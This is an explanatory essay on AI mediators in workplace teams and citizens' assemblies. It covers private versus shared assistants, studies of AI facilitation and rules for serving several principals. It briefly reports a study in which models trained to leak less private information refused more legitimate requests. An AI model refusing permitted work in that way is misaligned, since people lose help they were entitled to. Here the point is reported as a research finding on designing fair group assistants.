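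This is a good reason not to treat every difference from an unfacilitated group as harmful. But a facilitator's influence can be more worrying than a member's. The other members know Ruth is arguing for her own preference and can argue back, but they may accept a supposedly neutral recap without question. Confident members also push different groups in different directions, so their effects may partly cancel out across many decisions. If thousands of groups use the same model, a small bias in that model could push them all the same way.

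A group can also ask its mediator to influence it. If the roof committee tells its mediator to challenge whichever contractor is ahead, and a good objection to B changes the committee's mind, the committee has received the help it requested. A request for help reaching agreement is much less specific, and does not permit the mediator to favor Ruth's 5% just because it was the first number mentioned.

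## Private and shared assistants in workplace teams

In a workplace, the employer usually chooses and buys the team's AI mediator, and decides what it can read and who can use it. The employer and the people in the meeting are then all principals, meaning those whose interests or instructions the AI is supposed to serve. The interests of employer and employees often overlap, but an employer may want to know things that employees would rather keep to themselves.

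Workplaces now use both private assistants, which each answer only one team member, and shared assistants, where the whole team sees every question and reply. Suppose Ruth manages a company's facilities team and Helen works in it. Without Helen knowing, Ruth could ask a private assistant to find weaknesses in Helen's argument against hiring a contractor. If Ruth asked a shared assistant, Helen would see the question and could respond.

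In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, private and shared facilitators helped groups equally. But every member earned a bonus for the same choice, and colleagues who want different outcomes could use private assistants against one another.

### What the assistants can see

Microsoft sells both private and shared assistants for Teams, its meeting and chat software. Copilot is the private one. Microsoft suggests asking it "Where do we disagree on this topic?", which could help the whole team, or asking it to find holes in a particular participant's argument, which mainly helps the person asking.

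Facilitator is the shared assistant. It writes notes that any participant can edit, follows the agenda, runs timers and answers questions in the meeting chat. Microsoft's list of features doesn't include prompting quiet members or challenging an early consensus, so the experiments on those interventions reveal little about its effects. Facilitator ticks off an agenda item once discussion of it has started, whether or not everyone has had a chance to speak. If people use two languages, the notes cover only what they say in the language selected for the meeting.

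Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, launched Claude Tag in June 2026 for Slack, a chat program that divides a company's conversations into channels. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), each channel has one Claude that works with everyone in it. If one employee asks it to compare two contractors, a colleague can reply in the same thread and tell it to check their guarantees too.

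| Assistant | What it can draw on | Who can instruct it | Who sees its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in a Teams meeting | The discussion and meeting chat | Participants with a license, if the organizer allows it | Only the person who asked |
| Facilitator in a Teams meeting | The discussion, chat, shared documents and the web | Participants with a license | Everyone except external participants |
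| Copilot in a Teams group chat (preview) | Whatever the person asking can open, and the web | Members with a license | Everyone, sometimes after the person asking approves |
| Claude Tag in a Slack channel (beta) | The channel, other Slack messages it can search, and tools that administrators connect | Anyone in the channel, by default | Everyone in the channel |

Copilot in a group chat falls between the two arrangements. Everyone can see its answers, but it bases them on documents and messages available to the person who asked, so Ruth and Helen could ask the same question and get different answers. If an answer uses something that other members can't open, the person who asked sees a preview and can approve or reject it. Microsoft designed this step to protect confidential material, but it also lets Ruth withhold an answer based on a damaging report on B that only she can open. If she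 clicks "Reject," the others will learn only that Copilot could not share a response.

Claude Tag keeps notes for each channel, including decisions the members have made. Anthropic says anyone in the channel can read, correct or remove these notes, so a mistake is easy to fix if somebody notices it. But Ruth could tell Claude to remember that the team agreed on B, while Helen believes they agreed on B only with a better guarantee. Claude would then start later tasks from Ruth's version.

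### Settings that the employer controls

Administrators decide which tools and information Claude can use in each channel. Everyone in the channel has the same access, and Anthropic says, "What Claude can do never changes based on who asked." A junior employee can therefore find out as much from the channel's assistant as a manager can, although the employer can restrict who can use it.

Licenses also affect who has influence. Microsoft says colleagues without a Copilot license can read Facilitator's answers but can't ask it anything. If a company licensed only its managers, only they could direct the assistant in meetings.

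The company that makes an assistant can overrule the employer. From December 2024, employers could choose a group of users for whom Copilot in meetings would refuse to judge people or infer their emotions. In March 2026, Microsoft extended the refusal to all users, whatever their employers preferred, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Teams Suppresses Sentiments in Meeting Chats* (2026). An employee who asks which participant made the most positive contribution now gets a polite refusal.

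Employees may also have a say as a group. Microsoft worked with works councils, which represent employees in some countries, on its own use of Copilot in Teams. Through a council, workers can object to a setting before it affects them, which is safer than complaining about a manager's question afterward.

### When a manager asks who opposed a plan

Suppose Ruth wants to hire contractor B but misses the meeting where her team discusses the choice. At the meeting, Helen says that B's guarantee excludes the chimney, and Omar agrees. The next day Ruth asks an assistant, "Who opposed B?"

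If the manager asks Claude in the team's channel who opposed B, everyone sees the question. Claude might reply, "Helen and Omar opposed B." Helen can correct this by explaining that she would accept B with a better guarantee. But some of the team may say less next time, after seeing their manager ask for names.

If Ruth asks Copilot, only she sees the answer. Her team won't become nervous about a question they don't know she asked, but they can't correct a mistake in the answer either. Copilot refuses to judge people, but it would probably still answer, because Ruth is asking what people said, and Microsoft's suggested prompts include asking how a participant responded to a proposal. Once she has the names, she can judge the people herself.

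Helen may not be able to withdraw her objection by deleting it. If Claude read it in a Slack thread before she deleted it, the transcript of Claude's session would still contain it. Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion* explains that these transcripts record who sent each message and the earlier versions of edited messages. During the beta, Anthropic keeps the transcripts until someone takes an action that deletes them, such as removing the channel. According to Anthropic, administrators have no page for browsing the messages people send Claude, but they can read any thread in a channel they belong to, as other members can.

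Equal access to Claude doesn't make the situation fair. Helen could ask it who had opposed her own plans, but Ruth writes Helen's performance review, not the other way around.

A better answer might be, "Two people objected because B's guarantee excludes the chimney. Nobody has asked B to extend it." Ruth would then know how to improve her plan, but not whom to blame. She may still have a good reason to want a name, such as to ask which clause worried Helen. The assistant could then post a request for whoever raised the guarantee to contact Ruth, leaving the choice to Helen. In a small team, though, Ruth could probably guess who had objected.

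### What happened when pairs of employees used AI

Most early research on generative AI at work measured what individuals produced. Microsoft's *New Future of Work Report 2025* is part of a research program that, according to Microsoft, concentrated in 2024 on measuring generative AI's effects in the workplace and now focuses on communication, teams and learning. The program is also meant to help Microsoft's customers, so the company has an interest in the results.

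The best-known field experiment on teams took place at the household products company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 791 employees to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool. The tool was based on GPT-4 (or GPT-4o in July), which newer models have long surpassed. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants spent a day on real problems from their own business units, such as ideas for new products or packaging. Experts rated the proposals without knowing which condition each came from.

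| Condition | Proposals | Quality, compared with working alone without AI | Rated in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 154 | – | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | +0.24 standard deviations | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

People who worked alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. Pairs with AI did not do significantly better than pairs without it (p = 0.24), so the experiment is weak evidence that AI improves a team's work. Pairs with AI produced the largest share of top proposals, but their lead over pairs without AI could also be due to chance (p = 0.19).

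The results also bear on whether employees with AI still need colleagues. Having a partner raised quality by 0.24 standard deviations without AI, but by only 0.02 with AI. The standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.20 to +0.24 for the effect with AI, so a partner might still be as useful as before. The experiment also scored only the proposal. A colleague may be valuable for other reasons, such as having to carry out the decision or being willing to say that it is a bad idea.

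Each person or pair came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for individuals and pairs with AI. AI users still chose better ideas on average because they had better ideas to choose from. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that an AI's approval may weaken people's judgment, whereas human teammates naturally disagree. They did not test this explanation, but it is a reason to be careful about letting an assistant that is good at generating options also help a team choose between them.

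The researchers also conclude that AI reduced the dominance of one partner over the other. Without AI, pairs' proposals tended to be either technical or commercial, as if one partner had prevailed. With AI, more proposals fell in between. This evidence is indirect. The coefficient they used, which rises as a distribution separates into two clusters, was 0.564 without AI and 0.482 with it, but a flat distribution would score about 0.556, so the clusters were not very distinct even without AI. People working alone with AI also wrote more balanced proposals, and many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences. The balance may therefore have come from the AI's writing rather than from more equal influence between partners. Measuring how much each partner spoke and whose suggestions survived would be a better test.

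### Rank, careers and lasting relationships

The pairs at Procter & Gamble had real jobs and worked on real problems, but they were mostly strangers who worked together remotely for one day. The AI didn't manage their conversation.

Members of an established team risk more when they disagree openly. The juniors in the experiment by Lee and colleagues risked a small bonus, but an employee who annoys a manager may lose a promotion. Colleagues also remember who opposed whom, and Helen may need Ruth's help next month. But people who know each other well may need a mediator less. If Omar knows that Helen always reads the contract, he can ask her about the guarantee himself.

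Rank can also discourage people from using a tool designed to help them. This happened when Houtti and colleagues took their feedback agent, Emily, from the laboratory to a consulting firm, so employers can't assume that a laboratory result will carry over to their own meetings.

An employer that relies on satisfaction surveys might renew its contract for a tool that changes only how people rate their meetings. People rated meetings with the virtual co-host as better even though they did not act on its advice. Houtti and colleagues suspect a placebo effect, since the co-host's presence and questions may have led people to see the meetings more favorably.

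### Whether people speak less freely when software records them

Automatic notetakers are already common. A law firm commissioned a July 2026 survey of 500 employed Americans, in which 33% said a notetaker had been present in their work meetings and another 22% didn't know whether anyone had recorded theirs. Among those who had been in a meeting with a notetaker, only 35% said someone always asked their permission first, according to KEYT, a California television station.

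People have practical reasons to be careful around these tools. Fortune (2026) describes meetings where employees leave but their AI assistant stays, records the gossip that follows and emails a transcript to the whole team. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) discusses a US case in which a notetaker circulated allegedly discriminatory remarks made after a participant left. Exposing such remarks can help the person they concern, who may have no other evidence. But an employee who has read about these cases may hesitate to call a manager's plan a mistake.

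Direct evidence that recording makes people less candid is limited. *Global Effects of Recording Online Meetings* (2026), from ASAE, an American organization for association managers, reports that some qualitative studies suggest a chilling effect. An executive at the consulting firm Korn Ferry describes people who feel "on guard" because they are thinking about who will read the transcript. This observation is plausible, but it does not measure the effect.

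*AutoMeet* (2025), a test of automated minutes in automotive engineering, asked people whether they would agree to a recording. On a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no), the 41 answers averaged 1.59. When asked for reasons against recording, 12 people mentioned confidential information, and four said that recording inhibits open discussion and creative ideas. However, the question included a promise that the company would delete the recording after processing it and never use it for anything else. People might be less willing if their employer kept the transcript and their manager could search it, and those who agreed might still speak less freely while being recorded.

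The most specific claim about real meetings comes from a study by a researcher and Read AI, a company that sells an AI assistant. According to Fortune, the study found that recording meetings leads non-managers to speak nearly as much as managers. Showing that recording caused this would require comparing these meetings with similar unrecorded ones. Even then, equal speaking time wouldn't show that people felt free to disagree.

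A company could run a better test by choosing at random which of its regular meetings to record. After every meeting, an outside researcher could ask people privately whether they had held back a doubt, and promise not to show their answers to the employer. Counting objections in the transcripts wouldn't work, because the unrecorded meetings wouldn't have transcripts.

Keeping less of what people say might help in the meantime. Microsoft (2025) announced that new Teams meetings would by default let people use Copilot without saving a transcript. The speech data would then be unavailable after the meeting, so Ruth couldn't ask the next day who had opposed B. But Microsoft also said that people's conversation history with Copilot would persist. If someone had asked Copilot during the meeting to list the objections and who raised them, that list could still be available afterward.

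## Citizens' assemblies and public consultations

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen partly by lot, who study a public question and recommend what to do about it. In a public consultation, a government asks for opinions and usually anyone can answer. Both can produce more material than officials have time to read, so organizers have begun to use AI to record, sort and summarize it. People invited to an assembly can decline more easily than employees called to a meeting, so their feelings about AI can affect who attends and therefore the outcome.

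### From invitation to vote

A Finnish assembly on household energy use met on six days in January and February 2025. Jäske, Leino and colleagues (2025), in *Tekoäly puntaroivan kansalaiskeskustelun tukena* ("AI in support of deliberative citizens' discussion"), describe how they organized it:

1. They invited 8,000 adults, drawn at random from the population register, and 186 volunteered. An algorithm then picked about 70 volunteers who together resembled the population in age, gender, education, type of home and region.
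2. Members received briefing material, listened to experts and questioned them.
3. They discussed the subject in small groups, each with a trained moderator, and drafted facts and recommendations.
4. Between meetings, the organizers sorted the drafts by theme. Members then combined and rewrote them.
5. Members voted on which drafts to keep, which left eight facts and 22 recommendations, and adopted the final statement unanimously. Officials from two ministries received it at a public event in March.

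Random invitations don't produce a random group, because people decide whether to accept. Only 2.3% of those invited to the energy assembly volunteered. More women than men dropped out, so the organizers held an extra recruitment round for women, but the final group of 54 still had too many men and too many university graduates. The algorithm can balance a group only on characteristics that the organizers record, and only if enough people of each kind volunteer.

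### ChatGPT in the energy assembly

The organizers used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to condense part of the briefing material, merge the small groups' questions for the experts, sort the draft facts and recommendations, and help draft the statement. Members found it most useful for condensing information. They were more divided about the merged questions, which some thought had become too general and not critical enough.

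Suppose one group wants to ask why tenants should pay for a landlord's outdated heating, and ChatGPT merges this question with two others into "How should the costs of heating be shared?" An expert could answer the merged question at length without mentioning landlords. At one of the Helsinki meetings, members chose and asked their own questions, which avoids this problem but takes more time.

Jäske and colleagues recommend that assembly members always be able to check and edit what the AI writes. Their surveys can't show whether ChatGPT changed the assembly's recommendations, because there was no similar assembly without ChatGPT to compare it with.

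A randomized trial with about 400 Finnish university students in spring 2026 could help fill that gap. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes*, a conference abstract by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes the design but gives no results. The trial separately varies whether students use AI to learn about the subject and whether AI helps integrate their different viewpoints, which gives four conditions. The researchers measure knowledge, attitudes, trust, and how students rate the discussion and its result.

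The students discussed the use of AI in higher education, which could complicate the findings. A poor AI summary may itself make a student more skeptical of AI in universities, whatever the other students argue.

### Recording, sorting and checking what people say

Governments also use AI for simpler tasks, such as translation. People Powered's *Using AI during a participatory process, part 1* found that 19 of 30 digital participation platforms offered AI translation, making it the most common AI feature. Human translation is generally more accurate, but many organizers can't afford it in several languages.

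Transcription is often the first step, so its errors carry over into later steps. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) studied a tool that transcribes and summarizes public comments at council meetings in Ann Arbor and Seattle. Earlier research had found that speech recognition makes substantially more errors with Black speakers than with White speakers, and that it sometimes invents words during long silences. The tool's designers removed the silent passages and linked each summary to video of the original comments. The links let people check a summary, but someone has to suspect a mistake first. The study also provides little evidence of how the people most exposed to these errors see the tool, since 78% of its participants were White.

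Some tools analyze a discussion as it happens. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (2026) describes a trial at a Brussels think tank, where software transcribed a four-expert panel held in front of an audience of 25, picked out the main themes and summarized each speaker's position. The description comes from the developers and does not establish that the audience understood the panel better.

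Dembrane, a Dutch company, lets participants correct the AI's interpretation of their discussion before they leave. According to Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to?* (2026), a consultant's blog post, people record their small-group conversations on their own phones. The software transcribes the recordings and identifies themes, which the participants then challenge and refine together. This should catch some errors that a later reader would miss, because the people who spoke know what they meant. But someone who was reluctant to object during the discussion may be just as reluctant to tell the room that the AI left out their objection.

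Dembrane claims almost 3,000 projects and about 20,000 recorded conversations in two years, and it has supported a citizens' assembly in Luxembourg. These figures show that organizers use the product. Evaluators would have to compare the AI's accounts before and after correction, and ask participants privately which version was more accurate.

Larger consultations often group participants by opinion. Pol.is, for example, finds people who vote alike on one another's statements. If 500 residents vote on 40 statements about parking, it might find one group that wants more spaces and another that wants fewer cars, and show that both support cheaper buses. The result depends on which statements people submit, since nobody can vote for an idea that isn't on the list. Sitra's *What do you think about AI, Finland?* describes a consultation in which people could propose their own statements at the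 beginning, so that important perspectives would be included. Sitra, a Finnish public innovation fund, also paid for the AI trial in the energy assembly.

Sensemaker, from Google's Jigsaw unit, helps interpret the results of such consultations. People Powered's *Using AI after a participatory process finishes* lists it as a "sensemaking" tool and notes that many AI features of this type are visible only to the organizers. This prevents participants from correcting how their views are represented.

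*Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) describes a project that condensed 2,480 experiences from a community into 124 stories, an average of 20 per story, and showed people the results. The stories helped people acknowledge opposing views, but they disagreed about whether AI-generated stories were authentic and whose voices mattered most. A combined story may be easier to read than 20 separate comments, but perhaps none of the contributors would recognize it as their own.

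### Automated and human moderators compared

The best evidence on automated moderation comes from deliberative polls, which end with a survey instead of an assembly's joint recommendations. Gelauff and colleagues, who developed Stanford's platform, report that more than 30,000 people had used it by the end of 2025. The largest event, in December 2022, brought together 7,863 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying and harassment in the metaverse.

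Besides managing the speaking queue and prompting silent members, the platform displays arguments for and against each proposal and flags abusive language. It also holds anonymous votes on procedural questions, such as whether to move on. Because it has no persona and writes no summaries, findings about it are weak evidence about talkative facilitators that run on language models.

In November 2023, organizers in Finland compared Stanford's online platform with human moderators in a Citizens' Parliament that discussed four proposals on drugs and fuel taxes (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, 2024, *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*). They invited 30,000 people, of whom 2,333 volunteered and 671 took part. They randomly assigned participants to meet in person with a human moderator, on Zoom with a human moderator, or on Stanford's platform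 without one. Each group had about ten people and met over a weekend.

| | In person, human moderator | Online, human moderator | Online, automated moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 200 | 234 | 237 |
| Very satisfied | 70% | 46% | 39% |
| Very or fairly satisfied | 95% | 93% | 83% |

Opinions moved in the same direction in all three settings and became less polarized. Across the whole event, participants' share of correct answers to eight factual questions also rose from 30% to 56%. Grönlund and Herne, in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode*, found slight differences in how much people changed, but conclude that overall the setting did not affect the outcomes.

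This is encouraging, but it may be due more to the information than to the moderators. Everyone received the same briefing material and could question experts. If the briefing and the experts changed people's minds, opinions would have shifted similarly however well the software moderated. The experiment had no group that received the information without discussing it, so it can't separate the effect of the information from that of the moderated discussion.

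The setting affected satisfaction. The gap between the two online settings was 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 16 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The lack of a human moderator may not fully explain the gap, because the two groups also used different software, and people may have disliked the queue or the time limit on speaking. The share who were very satisfied fell much more between the hotel and Zoom than between Zoom and the automated platform, which suggests that meeting in person also matters a great deal. Gelauff and colleagues acknowledge that they have not been able to reproduce online what happens over coffee and shared meals.

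The organizers' publicity was more positive than their data. *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*, a Sitra news article by Lovio, quotes Grönlund as saying that the setting did not seem to have a significant impact on participants' experience. But in their report, the organizers found a statistically significant difference in satisfaction (p < 0.001). Stanford researchers took part in the project, so it was not an independent test of their platform.

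*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports on an American poll in 2021, in which 962 people discussed climate policy on the platform and 661 others only answered the surveys. The participants changed their views significantly on 66 of 72 questions. This is good evidence that the event as a whole changed opinions, but not that automated moderation works as well as human moderation, because no group had a human moderator. According to the article, participants also rate the platform at least as highly as projects with human moderators. The Finnish experiment is better evidence for comparing the two kinds of moderation, because its participants attended the same event and were randomly assigned to their moderators.

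### Who stays away

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, asked whether people would want to take part if they knew that AI was involved. In February 2025, they ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,850 people chosen to be representative of German adults. Each person read about six tasks in an online discussion, such as summarizing contributions, checking facts or selecting participants. The survey randomly attributed three of the tasks to AI and three to humans. After reading about each task, people rated how interested they would be in taking part and what quality they expected, including whether the process would be fair and whether people like them would be heard.

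| | Human does the task | AI does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expected quality above the midpoint | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Willingness fell by 7.4 percentage points with AI, a loss of about one in six of the people who would otherwise have been willing. Expected quality fell by 9.4 points. People were especially hesitant about AI that processed information and arguments, the use researchers tend to find most promising, but they rated AI fact-checking about as highly as human fact-checking.

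Willingness to join fell by an average of 0.30 points on a seven-point scale. It fell most among people who saw greater risks and fewer benefits in AI, and among those less inclined to attribute human qualities to it. The study's coefficients imply a drop of about 0.47 points for people whose concern about AI's risks was one standard deviation above average, and 0.13 for those one standard deviation below. People who used AI less were also slightly more reluctant to join. General attitudes toward technology made no detectable difference.

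The 761 people who had at least once shown almost no interest in taking part with AI were asked why. Of these, 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans. A language model sorted the answers, so the percentages are approximate.

This reluctance could change an assembly's membership in a way that ordinary checks would miss. Suppose a city invites 2,000 people, half of whom worry about AI. If the invitation doesn't mention AI, 50 people from each half volunteer. If it does, 36 of the worried people and 48 of the others volunteer, so worried people make up 43% of the volunteers instead of 50%. The organizers could still choose a group with the right mix of ages, genders and education levels without noticing the difference. Even if an AI moderator then gave every member an equal chance to speak, it couldn't correct for the people who hadn't volunteered.

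This might matter little for an assembly about home insulation, but it would matter much more for one advising the city on facial recognition or on using AI to assess welfare claims, because the missing people would be those most likely to object. Organizers could ask volunteers about their attitudes toward AI and balance the group on the answers, as the energy assembly did with type of home. But this works only if enough skeptics volunteer.

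The German figures don't predict how many people would turn down a real invitation. Saying yes in a survey is easy, but only 2.3% of the people invited to the energy assembly and 7.8% of those invited to the Citizens' Parliament volunteered. Each respondent also saw some tasks done by humans and others by AI, which may have made the contrast more noticeable than it would be in a single invitation letter.

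Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest studying real invitations. An organizer sending 30,000 letters could mention AI in a random half of them. If people responded as they did to the Citizens' Parliament, the 15,000 letters that didn't mention AI would bring in about 1,170 volunteers. With the same proportional fall as in Germany, the other half would bring in about 980, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The organizer could also check whether the two groups of volunteers held different views.

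### Reluctance before, approval afterward

People who have used AI mediators often approve of them. Most participants were satisfied with Stanford's automated moderator, and people in the Habermas Machine experiments preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's results don't contradict this, because they come from different people answering different questions.

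People who approve of these discussions have already agreed to take part, often for money. The Citizens' Parliament paid each participant €200, and *Beyond Polarization* (2026) notes that polling firms recruit and pay the participants in deliberative polls on Stanford's platform. Suppose 40 people in 100 are willing to join a discussion with AI, and 33 of them like it. The organizers can truthfully report that 83% of participants were satisfied, although the other 60 people did not take part.

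People may also change their minds about an AI mediator after using one, especially if they expected it to judge their opinions and find that it mostly keeps time. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot suggested arguments during ten-minute group discussions in two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people. It broadened the range of arguments even when participants knew it was an AI. An AI label that keeps some people from joining may therefore make little difference to those already in the discussion.

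High approval also doesn't mean that people would choose AI over a human, because most participants experience only one version of an event and can't compare it with another. A satisfaction rate of 83% is high, but it is lower than the 93% for human moderators on Zoom.

If experience reassures people, organizers could offer a short trial session before asking them to commit. The energy assembly held optional sessions like this for practicing Zoom. A trial would not help people who object to AI on principle, who may already understand well how it works.

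### Being heard by a person

Some people object to AI mediation on principle because they see participation as more than supplying opinions. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch stress that democratic discussion should also give people a voice and recognition. On this view, a resident who describes living in a cold apartment wants someone to understand what it is like, and perhaps to feel responsible for helping. A model can accurately summarize the same words as a line about heating costs without anyone in government having listened. *Emancipation cannot be programmed*, a 2020 article by Alnemr, criticizes the theoretical and practical blind spots of algorithmic facilitation and recommends making the design of online discussions more democratic.

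The strength of this objection depends on which listener the AI replaces. On Stanford's platform, about ten other people still hear what each person says, and the software mostly keeps order. Across all three settings of the Citizens' Parliament, participants gave an average of 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether others had listened to them and their views. In a written consultation, the official who reads the responses may be the only listener. If an AI summarizes 5,000 responses and the official reads only the summary, no one has heard most of the people who wrote in. An assembly can use AI for drafting and still end with officials answering its members in person, as the energy assembly did.

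The main reply is that most people currently have no organized discussion to lose. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* takes up the political theorist Cristina Lafont's concern that if an assembly's members change their minds, the people left out of it may no longer feel represented by them. The article proposes letting far more people deliberate, moderated by software. A million people meeting at once in groups of ten would need 100,000 human moderators, and no government is likely to train and pay that many. Online meetings can also include people who can't travel because of their health or family, although they may exclude those without a good internet connection or a quiet room.

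This reply is convincing when the alternative is no discussion at all, but much weaker when a city replaces a human-moderated assembly it could have afforded. The savings make that tempting. Herne, one of the leaders of the Citizens' Parliament, called automated discussion "considerably less expensive." Cheap moderation also doesn't guarantee wide participation, because people who distrust AI may decline the larger event too.

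Organizers could let people choose between a human and an automated moderator. That would respect their wishes and might bring in some who would otherwise refuse to take part. But it would also sort them by their attitudes toward AI, so skeptics and enthusiasts would rarely meet in the same small group. In an assembly about AI, each group would be missing many of the people it most needed to hear from.

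## How to specify an AI that serves a group and not one user

An organizer who gives a group an AI mediator has to decide whom it should serve and what it should do when those people want different things. Otherwise, the mediator will mostly behave as its developers trained it to, and developers usually train models to satisfy one person at a time.

### Why ordinary training produces a user-serving AI

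Developers usually turn a language model into an assistant in two stages, the first of which trains it to reproduce good responses from many example conversations. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that these conversations normally have a single user. When several people write to such a model, the software typically joins their messages into one user message, with a name in front of each person's words. The model can read the names, but the format doesn't mark them as separate people with separate rights.

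The second stage is preference training. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model learns to give each response a score, called a reward, that predicts their choices. If one response scores d points higher than another, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). Developers then train the assistant to write responses that get high rewards.

The reward is a single number, so it doesn't record who preferred what. Suppose Ruth and Omar always prefer a recap that starts with contractor B's price, while Helen always prefers one that starts with B's guarantee. The price recap wins two thirds of the comparisons, so its reward will be about 0.69 points higher. The difference would be the same if all three members were nearly indifferent and each chose the price recap two times out of three. The assistant therefore learns the same behavior in both cases, even though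 the price recap always goes against Helen's preference in the first and the choice matters little to anyone in the second.

AI companies' rules for conflicting instructions can also suit one user better than several. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, sets out a "Chain of Command" that ranks OpenAI's instructions above those of developers who build products on its models, and developers' instructions above users'. In the October 2025 version, a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank. This makes sense when one person changes their mind, but if the rule were applied literally to a group chat, the AI would follow whoever wrote last. Helen could ask the AI to put her objection in the minutes, and Ruth could then tell it to leave the objection out.

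More training of the same kind may not fix this. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested 13 leading models that had to act for one person while dealing with others, and argues that helping whoever is speaking is the wrong goal in that setting too. Better prompts and further training, including training on a single reward, only traded one error for another, as models that leaked less private information also refused more legitimate requests. A facilitator needs to be fair to everyone instead of loyal to one person, but it faces the same trade-off between leaking and refusing.

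### An objective with several principals

Yang and colleagues propose a different goal for an AI with several principals. For a group of three, it should choose the action with the highest value of

w₁U₁(a; C₁, p₁) + w₂U₂(a; C₂, p₂) + w₃U₃(a; C₃, p₃),

considering only actions in the set F(C_share, Π). In the table, the small i stands for any one member.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example from the roof committee |
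|---|---|---|
| a | Something the AI could do, such as reply, use a tool or reveal a fact | Asking about B's guarantee |
| Uᵢ | Utility: how good the action is for a member, counting the task, their privacy and their preferences | How much the question helps Helen |
| wᵢ | How much that member's utility counts, from zero upward | 1 for each member |
| Cᵢ | The member's private information | A neighbor told Helen in confidence that B faces a lawsuit |
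| pᵢ | The member's authority | Omar is the treasurer |
| C_share | Information available to the group | Both contractors' quotes |
| Π | The policy on authority and access to information | Only Omar may approve payments |
| F | The actions that the policy allows | Anything except, for example, revealing the lawsuit without permission |

The policy sets two kinds of absolute limit. The AI may not satisfy a request from someone with less authority at the expense of a conflicting request from someone with more, and it may reveal private information only to people the policy authorizes. For example, the AI may not reveal Helen's secret even if all three members would gain from it.

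The formula doesn't determine the weights, which Yang and colleagues call "externally specified." Their benchmark covers only cases with fixed rules, such as a strict hierarchy or equal weights. They stress that their hierarchy is not a recommendation, because an AI that always favored senior people could reinforce power imbalances. They say that in practice, authority should come from an explicit policy, based for example on who owns a task or whom the group has put in charge of it, and that people should be able to contest the AI's decisions.

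An engineer can't work out from data alone how much weight to give each member's interests. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that a system can be transparent and perform almost perfectly while serving some people at others' expense. On this view, whose interests count is a question of governance. In a company, the employer would probably decide. A voluntary committee could start with equal weights and require everyone's agreement to change them.

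Large institutions have negotiated such weights before. Tessler and colleagues (2026) describe how patients, experts and advocates in the United States helped redesign the system for allocating donated kidneys. The resulting algorithm weighs ten variables. Patient groups and doctors widely praised it, but the process took 20 years.

### What each rule would choose

Even when members' interests have equal weight, an AI can combine them in several ways. Suppose a group of three has four options, P, Q, R and S, and each member honestly scores them out of 10.

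| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Sum | Lowest score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 2 | 40 |
| Q | 8 | 8 | 1 | **17** | 1 | 64 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 | **4** | 100 |
| S | 6 | 6 | 3 | 15 | 3 | **108** |

An AI that serves only member 1 picks P, as does one that follows a strict hierarchy with member 1 at the top. Adding the scores, which philosophers call the utilitarian rule, picks Q, even though it is member 3's worst option. Helping the worst-off member as much as possible, a rule named after the philosopher John Rawls, picks R. Multiplying the scores picks S. This favors members with low scores because raising a score from 1 to 2 doubles the product, while raising one from 8 to 9 increases it by only an eighth.

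These rules also respond differently when members score on different scales. If member 1 scored everything out of 100 while the others scored out of 10, the sum rule would switch to P, but the product rule would still pick S because every product would be ten times as large.

Changing the weights in the sum can't make S the only winner. Each member's score for S is one third of their score for Q plus two thirds of their score for R, so the total for S always lies between the totals for Q and R and can't exceed both. If members 1 and 2 each have a weight of 1, Q wins when member 3's weight is below 2, and R wins when it is above 2. A tiny change in that weight can therefore switch the group's choice from member 3's worst option to their best, skipping the compromise, S. A designer who wants S could take the logarithm of each score before adding, which gives the same winner as the product rule.

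None of these rules is uniquely fair. Members 1 and 2 do best under the sum rule, while member 3 does best when the AI protects the worst-off member. If they choose a rule after seeing the table, each can argue for the one that benefits them most. They are more likely to agree on a rule before they know the options.

The choice of rule may matter less when an AI can write new options that make concessions to the minority, as one seems to have done in Bakker and colleagues' 2022 experiment. A committee choosing between two existing contractors has less room for such concessions.

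### What members can gain by misreporting

Suppose member 3 claims that R is worth 10 instead of 4. The sum for R rises from 14 to 20, so the sum rule switches from Q to R, and member 3 gains three points by lying. The product rule would also switch to R.

The rule that protects the worst-off member rewards a different lie, in which members understate how much they value options other than their favorite. If member 1 claims that R and S are worth only 1 to them, P has the highest minimum, at 2, and member 1 gets their favorite.

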